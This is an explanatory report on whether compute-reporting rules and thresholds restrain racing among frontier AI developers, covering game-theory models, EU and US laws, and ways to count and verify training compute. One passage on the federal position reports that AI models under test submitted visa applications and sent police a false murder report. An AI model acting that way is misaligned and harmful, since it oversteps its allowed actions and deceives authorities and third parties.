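# Compute reporting requirements and whether they restrain racing among AI developers

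## What a compute report is and how it could slow a race

A compute report is a mandatory notice to a public authority that a training run has passed, or will pass, a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked on returning to office, set one of 10^26.

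Governments usually require such a notice because they want to know who is building the models that might do large-scale harm. Whether the notice also slows the competition between developers is less obvious, because it does not itself forbid or delay anything. Restraint here means a delay, a smaller run or added precautions that a developer would not otherwise have chosen. A notice can lead to restraint only if someone reacts to it, such as the developer that files it, a rival or the authority.

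### Training compute and how to estimate it

An AI model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training repeatedly passes data through the model and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed.

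One way to calculate the figure is from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 A100s one week. Real runs need more because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a public database of AI models, puts typical use at 30 to 50% of peak performance. At 40%, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 13,000 A100s ten weeks.

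Outsiders seldom have a developer's chip records. If they know the model's size and the amount of data, they can count operations instead, and for language models there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change (the backward pass) takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. If the developer runs the same data through the model several times, the tokens are counted each time.

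DeepSeek-V4-Pro makes a good worked example because the company behind it published both numbers. According to DeepSeek (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model: the network contains many sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. Only 49 billion parameters are active for any one token, and those are the ones that go into the formula. The training data came to 33 trillion tokens. So:

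6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just under 10^25 and about a tenth of 10^26. Mistakenly using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the calculation would give 3.2 × 10^26 and place the model above both thresholds. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3.

The estimate is precise enough to place V4-Pro below 10^26, but not to show which side of 10^25 it falls on. Epoch AI allows an error of a factor of three in either direction even for its best-documented entries, and its estimate for V4-Pro is only 3% short of 10^25. The 33 trillion tokens also cover only pretraining, the long main run, and not the shorter stages that follow it. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning, one of those stages, usually adds about 1% to pretraining compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small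 robotics model. An addition of 14% would carry V4-Pro over 10^25, so whether a model this close crosses the threshold depends on what the law requires the developer to count.

### Why governments chose compute as the trigger

Lawmakers care about risk, and compute is a poor measure of it, so the case for using compute is mostly practical. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, acknowledge that compute correlates imperfectly with a model's prediction error, as does prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. The link between compute and capability may also be weakening. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, notes that xAI's Grok 4 had record amounts of pretraining data but was not markedly better than smaller models.

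Compute is measurable. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see, whereas a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use this contrast to argue that compute is the best place for governments to intervene. A cloud provider can count the operations a customer runs without learning anything about the model's design. Compute is also harder to game than a test score. A developer might lose little by tuning its model to score just below a benchmark threshold, but if it cuts compute without changing its methods, it gets a weaker model.

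Timing matters more for racing. A capability test needs a trained model, and a count of users needs a released one, but a developer can calculate a run's compute before the run ends and usually before it begins. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) from SK Telecom, a South Korean telecommunications company, describes how the team started with a schedule of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, calculated how many operations that would allow, and then chose the model's size to fit. The rule of thumb gives 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the model's 33 billion active parameters and 8.2 trillion tokens, well below either threshold. A developer that reports at the planning stage can still shrink the run, postpone it or add precautions.

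Few developers reach the thresholds, which keeps the burden off universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for the final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, using 2024 prices that they call optimistic. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP in its database of more than 3,700. Its list names about a dozen developers. This small number is convenient for an authority and probably also helps rivals keep track of one another.

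The small field of developers above the threshold may grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model with estimated training compute above 10^26. Its median projection is around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure ranges from about 10 to 80 depending on the scenario, and the projections count models rather than companies. Still, an authority that keeps its current threshold should expect many more reports.

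For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommend the threshold only as an "initial filter", an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches the same conclusion. Neither work proposes it as a way to slow competition, so anyone who expects it to have that effect has to explain how it would.

### Racing and pacing as two small games

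Racing means developing faster, or with fewer precautions, than a developer would without competition. Pacing means deliberately keeping capability from growing faster than safety work advances. Suppose two developers each choose once between racing and pacing, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented and represent how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice, including profit, prestige and the chance of a disaster.

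| The developer's choice | Payoff if the rival paces | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 1 |
| Race, when winning alone is a great prize | 4 | 2 |
| Race, when winning alone is dangerous | 2.5 | 2 |

When the prize is large, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing if its rival paces. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

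Now let p be the probability, in the developer's own estimate, that its rival will pace. The expected payoffs are:

pacing: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

racing: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

The payoff from racing is higher by exactly 1 whatever p is, so information alone doesn't change the choice here, even if a report moves p from 10% to 100%. Changing the choice would require different payoffs, for instance through a penalty of more than 1 on racing. However, the game assumes that each developer moves only once. If developers choose again every month, a rival can respond to a burst of speed by speeding up too, and the lone racer keeps its advantage only for the detection lag, the time before the rival learns of the change of pace.

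In the other case the lone racer gets 2.5 instead of 4. A developer might see things this way if it believed that a model rushed out ahead of the safety work could cause a disaster that would hit the winner too. Pacing is still worth 1 + 2p, but racing is now worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p. Pacing is better when

1 + 2p > 2 + 0.5p, that is, when p > 2/3.

A developer that gives its rival an even chance of pacing will race, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.25 and pacing only 2. If it becomes 80% confident that its rival will pace, it will pace too, for an expected 2.6 rather than 2.4 from racing. This is an assurance problem, in which each side prefers to pace if and only if it is confident enough that the other will. It is a stable outcome for both to pace, and also for both to race, and which one occurs depends on what the developers believe about each other. Credible information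 can therefore help, but it can also do harm. News of a rival's enormous training run might lower a developer's confidence that the rival will pace from 80% to 60%, and so start a race that would not have happened without the news.

The two-thirds figure comes from the invented payoffs. If the lone racer gets T and the other numbers stay the same, the confidence that pacing requires is 1/(4 − T). The developer needs to be 50% sure when T is 2 and about 91% sure when T is 2.9. Once T reaches 3, no amount of confidence makes pacing the better choice. The result therefore depends heavily on how much each developer values winning alone, and rivals may value it differently. A developer that values it highly enough will race regardless. Its more cautious rival, if it understands this, will set p near zero and race as well.

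### Three routes from a report to restraint

The following sections test three ways a compute report might lead to restraint, and the games show what each has to achieve.

A developer may hold back because an authority is watching. It knows that officials will read its report and may ask what precautions accompany the run, and it would rather have good answers. This works even if rivals learn nothing, provided that racing becomes less attractive to the developer that files the report. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the discomfort must lower the payoff from racing by more than 1. An authority that doesn't read the reports is unlikely to cause that much discomfort.

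Reports may also give rivals assurance about one another. This would change developers' beliefs but not their payoffs, so it can help only where they already face an assurance problem. Competitors learn nothing from a report to an authority unless the authority passes on information that is credible, recent and relevant to the pace of development. The size of one training run may not indicate that pace. Heim and Koessler raise the possibility, in a single sentence, that outside checks on compute could allow verifiable commitments between companies, and even between states, while protecting business secrets.

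Finally, the authority may act on what it learns, by bringing developers to a common slower pace or by imposing one. Sastry and colleagues treat reporting and slowing down separately. They class required reporting of training compute as visibility, changes to the overall pace of AI progress as allocation (influence over which systems get built, when and by whom), and physical caps on compute as enforcement. The co-authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable at all. Under this scheme, a report only informs the authority, which needs some further power to slow anyone down.

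That power can be modest if it is combined with assurance. A penalty of 1.5 that falls only on a developer racing alone cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, and the payoffs then match those of the assurance problem. Pacing becomes the better choice for any developer at least two-thirds confident that its rival will pace too, so information that was useless before the penalty can now affect its decision.

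## What developers must report, to whom and when

Whether a compute report can restrain the developer that files it or reassure its rivals depends on what triggers the legal duty to report, when the developer must file, and who may read the report.

The revoked US order required developers to tell the government about large training runs, and the EU's AI Act still does. The newer US state laws mostly use compute to decide which companies they cover, then require those companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. Under California's law, for example, a company can start a training run of any size without notifying the state.

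### The US order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The company had to tell the federal government about current and planned training, the security around it, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the model's safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and total computing power. Because the duty was ongoing and covered plans, officials could in principle learn of a training run before it began.

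The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain controls over the economy. According to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024), the department began collecting reports in January 2024, and a spokesperson declined to name the companies that had to comply. Rivals could guess, since so few developers were large enough, but they had no official information about who had reported or what. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the companies had committed to a set of categories for their safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. Even an official with all the reports might therefore have struggled to compare them.

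The order gave the Commerce Department no power to approve or stop a training run. Industry groups objected that a government review process would slow innovation, Axios reported, but any delay could only have come from the developer's caution or the time it spent on tests and paperwork. Under the Defense Production Act, a wilful failure to report carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of compute for a single run at 10^26 FLOP, which Heim and Koessler estimated at about $70 million.

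In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. This would have given officials earlier warning than any of the state laws that followed. But a company that decided on a run just after filing could have waited almost three months to report it. A 70-day run, the length SK Telecom planned for A.X K2, could have started and finished in that time.

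The department never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. An earlier proposal, from January 2024, would instead have required US cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their services to train AI models.

### The European notice and the moment of knowing

Once a general-purpose model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must then notify the European Commission. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

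Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify, counted from when the model passes the threshold or when it becomes known that it will. These dates can be months apart. Suppose a developer reserves chips 60 days before a 100-day run that uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady rate. The model passes the 10^25 threshold on day 20. If the developer "knew" when it reserved the chips, notice is due 46 days before training starts. If only the actual crossing counts, notice is due on day 34. Under that second reading, a 100-day run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would cross the threshold on day 91, and notice would not be due until day 105, after training had ended.

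The earlier date seems the better reading because, according to one of the Act's recitals, training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so a provider can know before the run is complete whether its model will reach the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, propose that the notice fall due when the developer commits the resources for pretraining. They add that what counts as reasonable certainty still needs clarifying. That matters most for a model as close to the threshold as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which further training after the main run could push over it. The largest models, which matter most for a race, pass 10^25 early in the run on any reading.

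The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate the model and demand technical documentation, which must include the compute used and the training time. In serious cases it can require the provider to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. These measures would hurt a developer that had rushed, but the Commission could not impose them simply because a training run was large or fast. A model that the developer keeps for its own research may also fall outside the Act, which mainly governs models that companies place on the market.

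### State laws that use compute to decide who is covered

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model.

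Developers report other information to the state in confidence. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. Larger developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, every three months unless they agree on another schedule. The penalty for a violation can be up to $1 million, according to an explainer from CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster.

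The quarterly summary is the part of SB 53 most relevant to racing. A developer can use its strongest model to speed up its own research for months before the public hears of it, and officials may first learn of this from the summary. But the developer writes the summary, which must describe risks but need not give the next run's compute or start date. Incident reports are even less useful for tracking the pace of development, because a company that trains a very large model without an incident doesn't have to file one.

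New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to make safety disclosures and to report incidents within 72 hours. It creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike the other two laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires developers, from 2028, to have an independent auditor check every year whether they comply with their safeguards. An auditor might notice that a company had cut corners to release a model sooner, though up to a year later.

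The preference for safety plans over compute reports probably reflects industry practice and influence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Companies already published safety frameworks but treated their training schedules as commercial secrets. Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI had helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation.

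The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws, so far without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts as a December 2025 executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement.

### The federal position in December 2026

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report their training runs. CNA explained in September 2026 that developers also do not have to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the following month that the administration had not published it. In early December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption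 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation.

Anthropic told the authorities that its models had submitted visa applications through the State Department's website during testing and had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responded in October with a statement to every company that develops AI. The Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* quotes it as calling notification and repair a critical national security duty and in no way optional. The statement sounded as if it imposed a legal duty but did not specify penalties. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which draws on Axios through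 the Anadolu news agency, says it is unclear how anyone would monitor compliance.

Clayton's remarks suggest that the demand had no legal force. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on 17 October he cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting. President Trump created the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Clayton, who is designing the incident reporting, wanted the government to be informed at each step but said that the aim was not to slow developers down: "we're also not holding people back from making these developments".

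The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, proposes a more detailed scheme. It would cover anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties would fall on "large" frontier developers, which over the preceding 36 months have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. These companies would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce before they could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model.

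The registration form contains nothing about training, so registering would not give notice of a training run before it starts. The company would give its names, addresses, owners and contact persons, renew the form yearly and pay a fee. The Under Secretary would publish a list of registered companies, but rivals would learn from it only that a company is a large frontier developer, which they almost certainly knew already. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

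The bill's other duties resemble California's but have shorter deadlines. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and large developers would send a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Only officials with a specific need to know and state attorneys general who opted in could read these reports. Congress and the president would receive an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year, the first by January 2028.

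Unlike the state laws, the bill would also let an official stop development. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable on a new finding. Penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day. Evidence that a company was racing would not by itself justify an order.

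The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction and referral to committee on 23 July 2026. In September its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On 19 November his co-sponsor Lori Trahan instead outlined a rewrite that would preserve stronger state laws and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The full text was still unpublished at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)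 that the shape of their AI legislation is not yet clear.

Two other proposals don't rely mainly on compute. One is the AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill from Nathaniel Moran that would have the Commerce Department designate models by capability. Their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, this includes evidence that a model can autonomously speed up the development of more powerful systems.

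Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models. The group set out the main terms in August, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on its framework in late October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The group's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) calls for confidential quarterly disclosures to the federal government, based on metrics that an auditor could check, and for notice of any material change within four business days. If AI systems come to do much of the research, these disclosures might track a developer's speed better than the size of its last training run does.

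### How much of this reaches rivals

The table sets out the main duties and proposals side by side.

| Duty and status | Trigger | When the developer must act | What it must state | Who receives it, and who else may see it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Training above 10^26 operations | Before and during training, continuously | Current and planned training, security, holders of the weights, test results | Commerce Department, in confidence | $10,000 and a year in prison |
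| Commerce Department rule (proposed 2024, never final) | A run above 10^26, under way or planned within six months | Every quarter | The run or plan, then answers to questions | Commerce Department, in confidence | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 (in force) | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or knowing that the model will cross it | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | European Commission; the public sees a list of models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
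| California SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 and revenue decide who is covered | At release; every three months for internal use; within 15 days for incidents | Safety framework, model report, internal-use risks, incidents | The public sees frameworks and model reports; the Office of Emergency Services receives the rest | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 and revenue decide who is covered | Within 72 hours for incidents | Safety framework, incidents | The public sees frameworks; a state office receives incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
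| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Development of frontier models | Every year | Compliance with safeguards | Independent auditor | — |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26, revenue and spending decide who is covered | On registration; at release; every three months for internal use; within 72 hours for incidents | Ownership and contacts, safety framework, model report, internal-use risks, incidents | The public sees the register, frameworks and model reports; the Under Secretary and some state attorneys general receive the rest | $1 million per violation per day |
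| Americans for Responsible Innovation (proposal of August 2026) | Status as a covered developer | Every quarter; within four business days for material changes | Use of AI in AI research, and human oversight of it | Federal government, in confidence | — |

Only the first three rows contain a compute report, and of these only the European one is in force. It can reach the Commission before training starts, so at least one authority can learn of a large run in time to ask about precautions.

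Rivals learn much less than officials do, because the earlier disclosures are confidential. Companies send plans for training runs and quarterly accounts of internal use only to officials, and publish model reports when they release the model. By then a competitor can try the model itself. A rival can learn from a published safety framework what a company has promised to do, and might become slightly more confident that the company will take precautions, but it learns little about how fast the company is currently moving.

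Europe's public list of models with systemic risk is a partial exception. If the Commission added models as soon as providers notified it, a developer might learn that a competitor was training a large model before the training ended. The Act requires the Commission to keep the list up to date but sets no deadline for adding a model, and an entry doesn't have to include the amount of compute or when training will end.

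The secrecy is reasonable because training plans are commercially valuable and incident reports may describe security holes that others could exploit. A regulator could still give developers useful information without revealing either, such as that none of them had reported a training run above a certain size in the past month. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires an authority to share such information, and the FRONTIER Act's yearly summary of incidents would not provide it.

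## What a compute figure reveals and how it can be checked

If an authority told developers that none of them had reported a training run above a certain size in the past month, each could still doubt that its rivals were holding back. A rival might have counted its compute differently from the others, or miscounted it. It might also be moving fast without a very large run.

### What goes into the count

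Pretraining always counts towards a compute figure, but there is disagreement about whether to count the work around it, which has grown. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models used to receive about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in all later stages. Reasoning models changed this proportion because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that succeed. Erben and colleagues estimate that the later stages made up about 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model.

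The attempts also use compute, sometimes far more than the adjustments. In an extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues propose counting any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model in its current state. Self-play counts under this rule because the games depend on how well the program currently plays.

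The compute used to generate synthetic data, which one model produces for training another, usually wouldn't count toward training compute, because a developer can reuse the data for any number of models. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this fits poorly with a recital of the AI Act, which lists generating synthetic data among the activities that add to training compute.

Developers also train versions they later abandon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves these out of the count in its *Issue Brief* because nothing from them goes directly into the final model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything the developer spends on the project. They criticise DeepSeek for reporting direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model without including the cost of R1, a stronger model from which V3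 had learned.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded versions | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Reusable synthetic data | No explicit rule | Leave out | Count |
| Work that only reduces risks to society | No exemption | Count if it changes the model's parameters | Leave out if the developer can justify it |
| Small or uncertain items | Approximate if the total changes by less than 5% | No detailed tracking if they come to less than 20% in all | Estimate and explain |

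A developer might use 5 × 10^25 FLOP on its final model, 3 × 10^25 on versions it discards and 2 × 10^25 on reusable synthetic data. It would report 5 × 10^25 FLOP under Erben and colleagues' rule and 10^26 under Casper and colleagues' rule. If two such developers used different rules, a rival could mistake the gap between their figures for a difference in pace.

The narrow count makes sense for deciding whether a particular model deserves scrutiny. The wide count seems better for judging a developer's pace, since a company that speeds up will probably run more experiments. But the wide count is harder to apply because, as Casper and colleagues concede, some basic research serves several projects at once. They would have developers explain how they counted such research in an itemised report that an auditor could examine. A developer also can't know the full total until the project ends,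 whereas it can calculate the compute for the planned final run in advance.

### Why equal compute no longer means equal capability

Compute still predicts broad performance fairly well. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models showing that models trained with more compute generally predict text better. But compute is a poor guide to particular skills. In one experiment they describe, researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on high-quality synthetic data, using about 2% of the compute of the original training, and its score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68%.

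The same thing happened at the frontier with OpenAI's GPT-5. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, but Epoch AI concludes that it was probably trained with less compute. OpenAI had focused on reinforcement learning with a smaller model. According to Epoch AI, the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer who spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training gets the same performance that previously took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training.

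Competition probably helped make the run smaller. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't have the time or the spare compute to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI infers this from outside the company, but if it is right, OpenAI's compute figure fell while the company was hurrying. A rival that saw only that figure might have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down, even though its spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

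One way to compare developers with different methods is to convert their figures:

equivalent compute = reported compute × efficiency factor

The efficiency factor is how many times more compute a reference method would need to reach the same performance. With a factor of 10, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to 5 × 10^26 FLOP with the reference method. Epoch AI calls its tenfold estimate rough, because it rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. If the true factor were 3, the equivalent would be 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and if it were 30, 1.5 × 10^27. An authority can't work out the factor from a compute report, because the factor depends on methods that developers keep secret and continually improve.

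Epoch AI expected the fall in compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra has since appeared, but it is hard to tell from public information whether the prediction was right. Solid public estimates are scarce for all closed frontier models of 2026, meaning those whose developers keep the parameters private. In July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong forum post, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for what is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Poleg's chart in *Frontier training compute* uses Epoch AI's database and runs to August 2026, but it doesn't name the models and comes with a warning that recent estimates may change.

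Outsiders know much more about what these models can do than about their compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on an index that combines many tests, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. A confidential compute report would therefore give an authority a number that it could not easily get elsewhere and that no outsider could readily correct. Anyone can redo the calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but for a closed model the authority itself would have to check the figure.

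### The work that happens after training

A developer can also speed up through internal deployment, which means using a model inside the company before or without releasing it, for example to write code, design experiments and analyse results. Better models can let the developer start its next training run sooner without making that run larger.

AI companies already rely on AI for coding. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI had generated about 90% of the company's internal code. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

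Even most research compute falls outside a figure for the final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and development and running models for users. Final training runs took a minority of its research compute in 2024, and Epoch AI found the same at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. If the same was true of OpenAI in 2025, its final runs used less than a quarter of its compute. The rest could have grown or shifted towards automated research without changing any figure for a final run.

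Kwon and Casper examined the laws that address internal use as they stood in January 2026 and report gaps, including in which systems the laws cover. The AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts those that exist solely for scientific research and development. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly mention internal use but don't define how extensive it must be. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, has no means of enforcement against systems that the developer never releases.

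Reports can also lag behind changes to internal models. Customers want products to stay stable, but a company can retrain an internal model and connect it to new tools whenever it likes. California and New York both require quarterly summaries of internal use, but neither defines which changes are important enough to report sooner. A developer could therefore give its researchers a much stronger system just after filing and have no clear duty to report it for almost three months.

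The authority also has few ways to notice an omission. Users, researchers and journalists soon find out what a public model can do, but not what an internal one can do. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. In AI, officials must know that a system exists before they can ask about it, and they depend on the company to tell them. Kwon and Casper analyzed legal texts, so they identify where a system could go unreported but not whether any has.

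### Checking a declared figure

The easiest check is to ask the developer to calculate the figure twice, once from the model's active parameters and training tokens and once from the speed and running time of its chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% of peak speed, the chips would need about 67 days to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI attributes to the model. If a developer used the same cluster for 67 days and declared 10^25 FLOP, an official could see that something was wrong, because even at 20% of peak speed the chips would have performed 1.9 × 10^25.

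Small discrepancies are harder to interpret. Erben and colleagues report that developers typically achieve between 20% and 60% of peak speed when training language models. The same chips could therefore have performed between 1.9 and 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP in those 67 days. For 23 models with both kinds of estimate, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest using the geometric mean of the two estimates and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance.

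This check needs no new technology and little new law, since the AI Act already lets the Commission demand the information. But the developer supplies the inputs to both calculations, so matching results show only that its account is consistent, and it could still be false.

Before training starts, an authority can compare only plans. Erben and colleagues propose that the first notice state the number and type of chips, the expected efficiency, and the shortest and longest likely duration. The developer would file again when training ended and when the model was final. With all three notices, the authority could see whether a run had started early, finished early or grown beyond the plan, and so learn more about pace than it could from the compute total alone.

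Electricity use offers a partly independent check. The AI Act requires documentation of a model's known or estimated energy use, which an official could compare with meter readings. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 OpenAI had 0.6 gigawatts of power for computing capacity equal to 386,000 H100s, or about 1.6 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, Meta's cluster would use roughly 41 gigawatt-hours in 67 days. A year later, OpenAI's power per H100-equivalent had fallen to about 1.1 kilowatts because newer chips do more with the same power. The official would therefore need to know which chips were running and what else in the building drew power.

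### Cloud providers as record keepers

The company that owns the chips can often supply better evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers of computing power keep records of large customers' use and help verify what those customers report. Banks already play a similar role in preventing money laundering.

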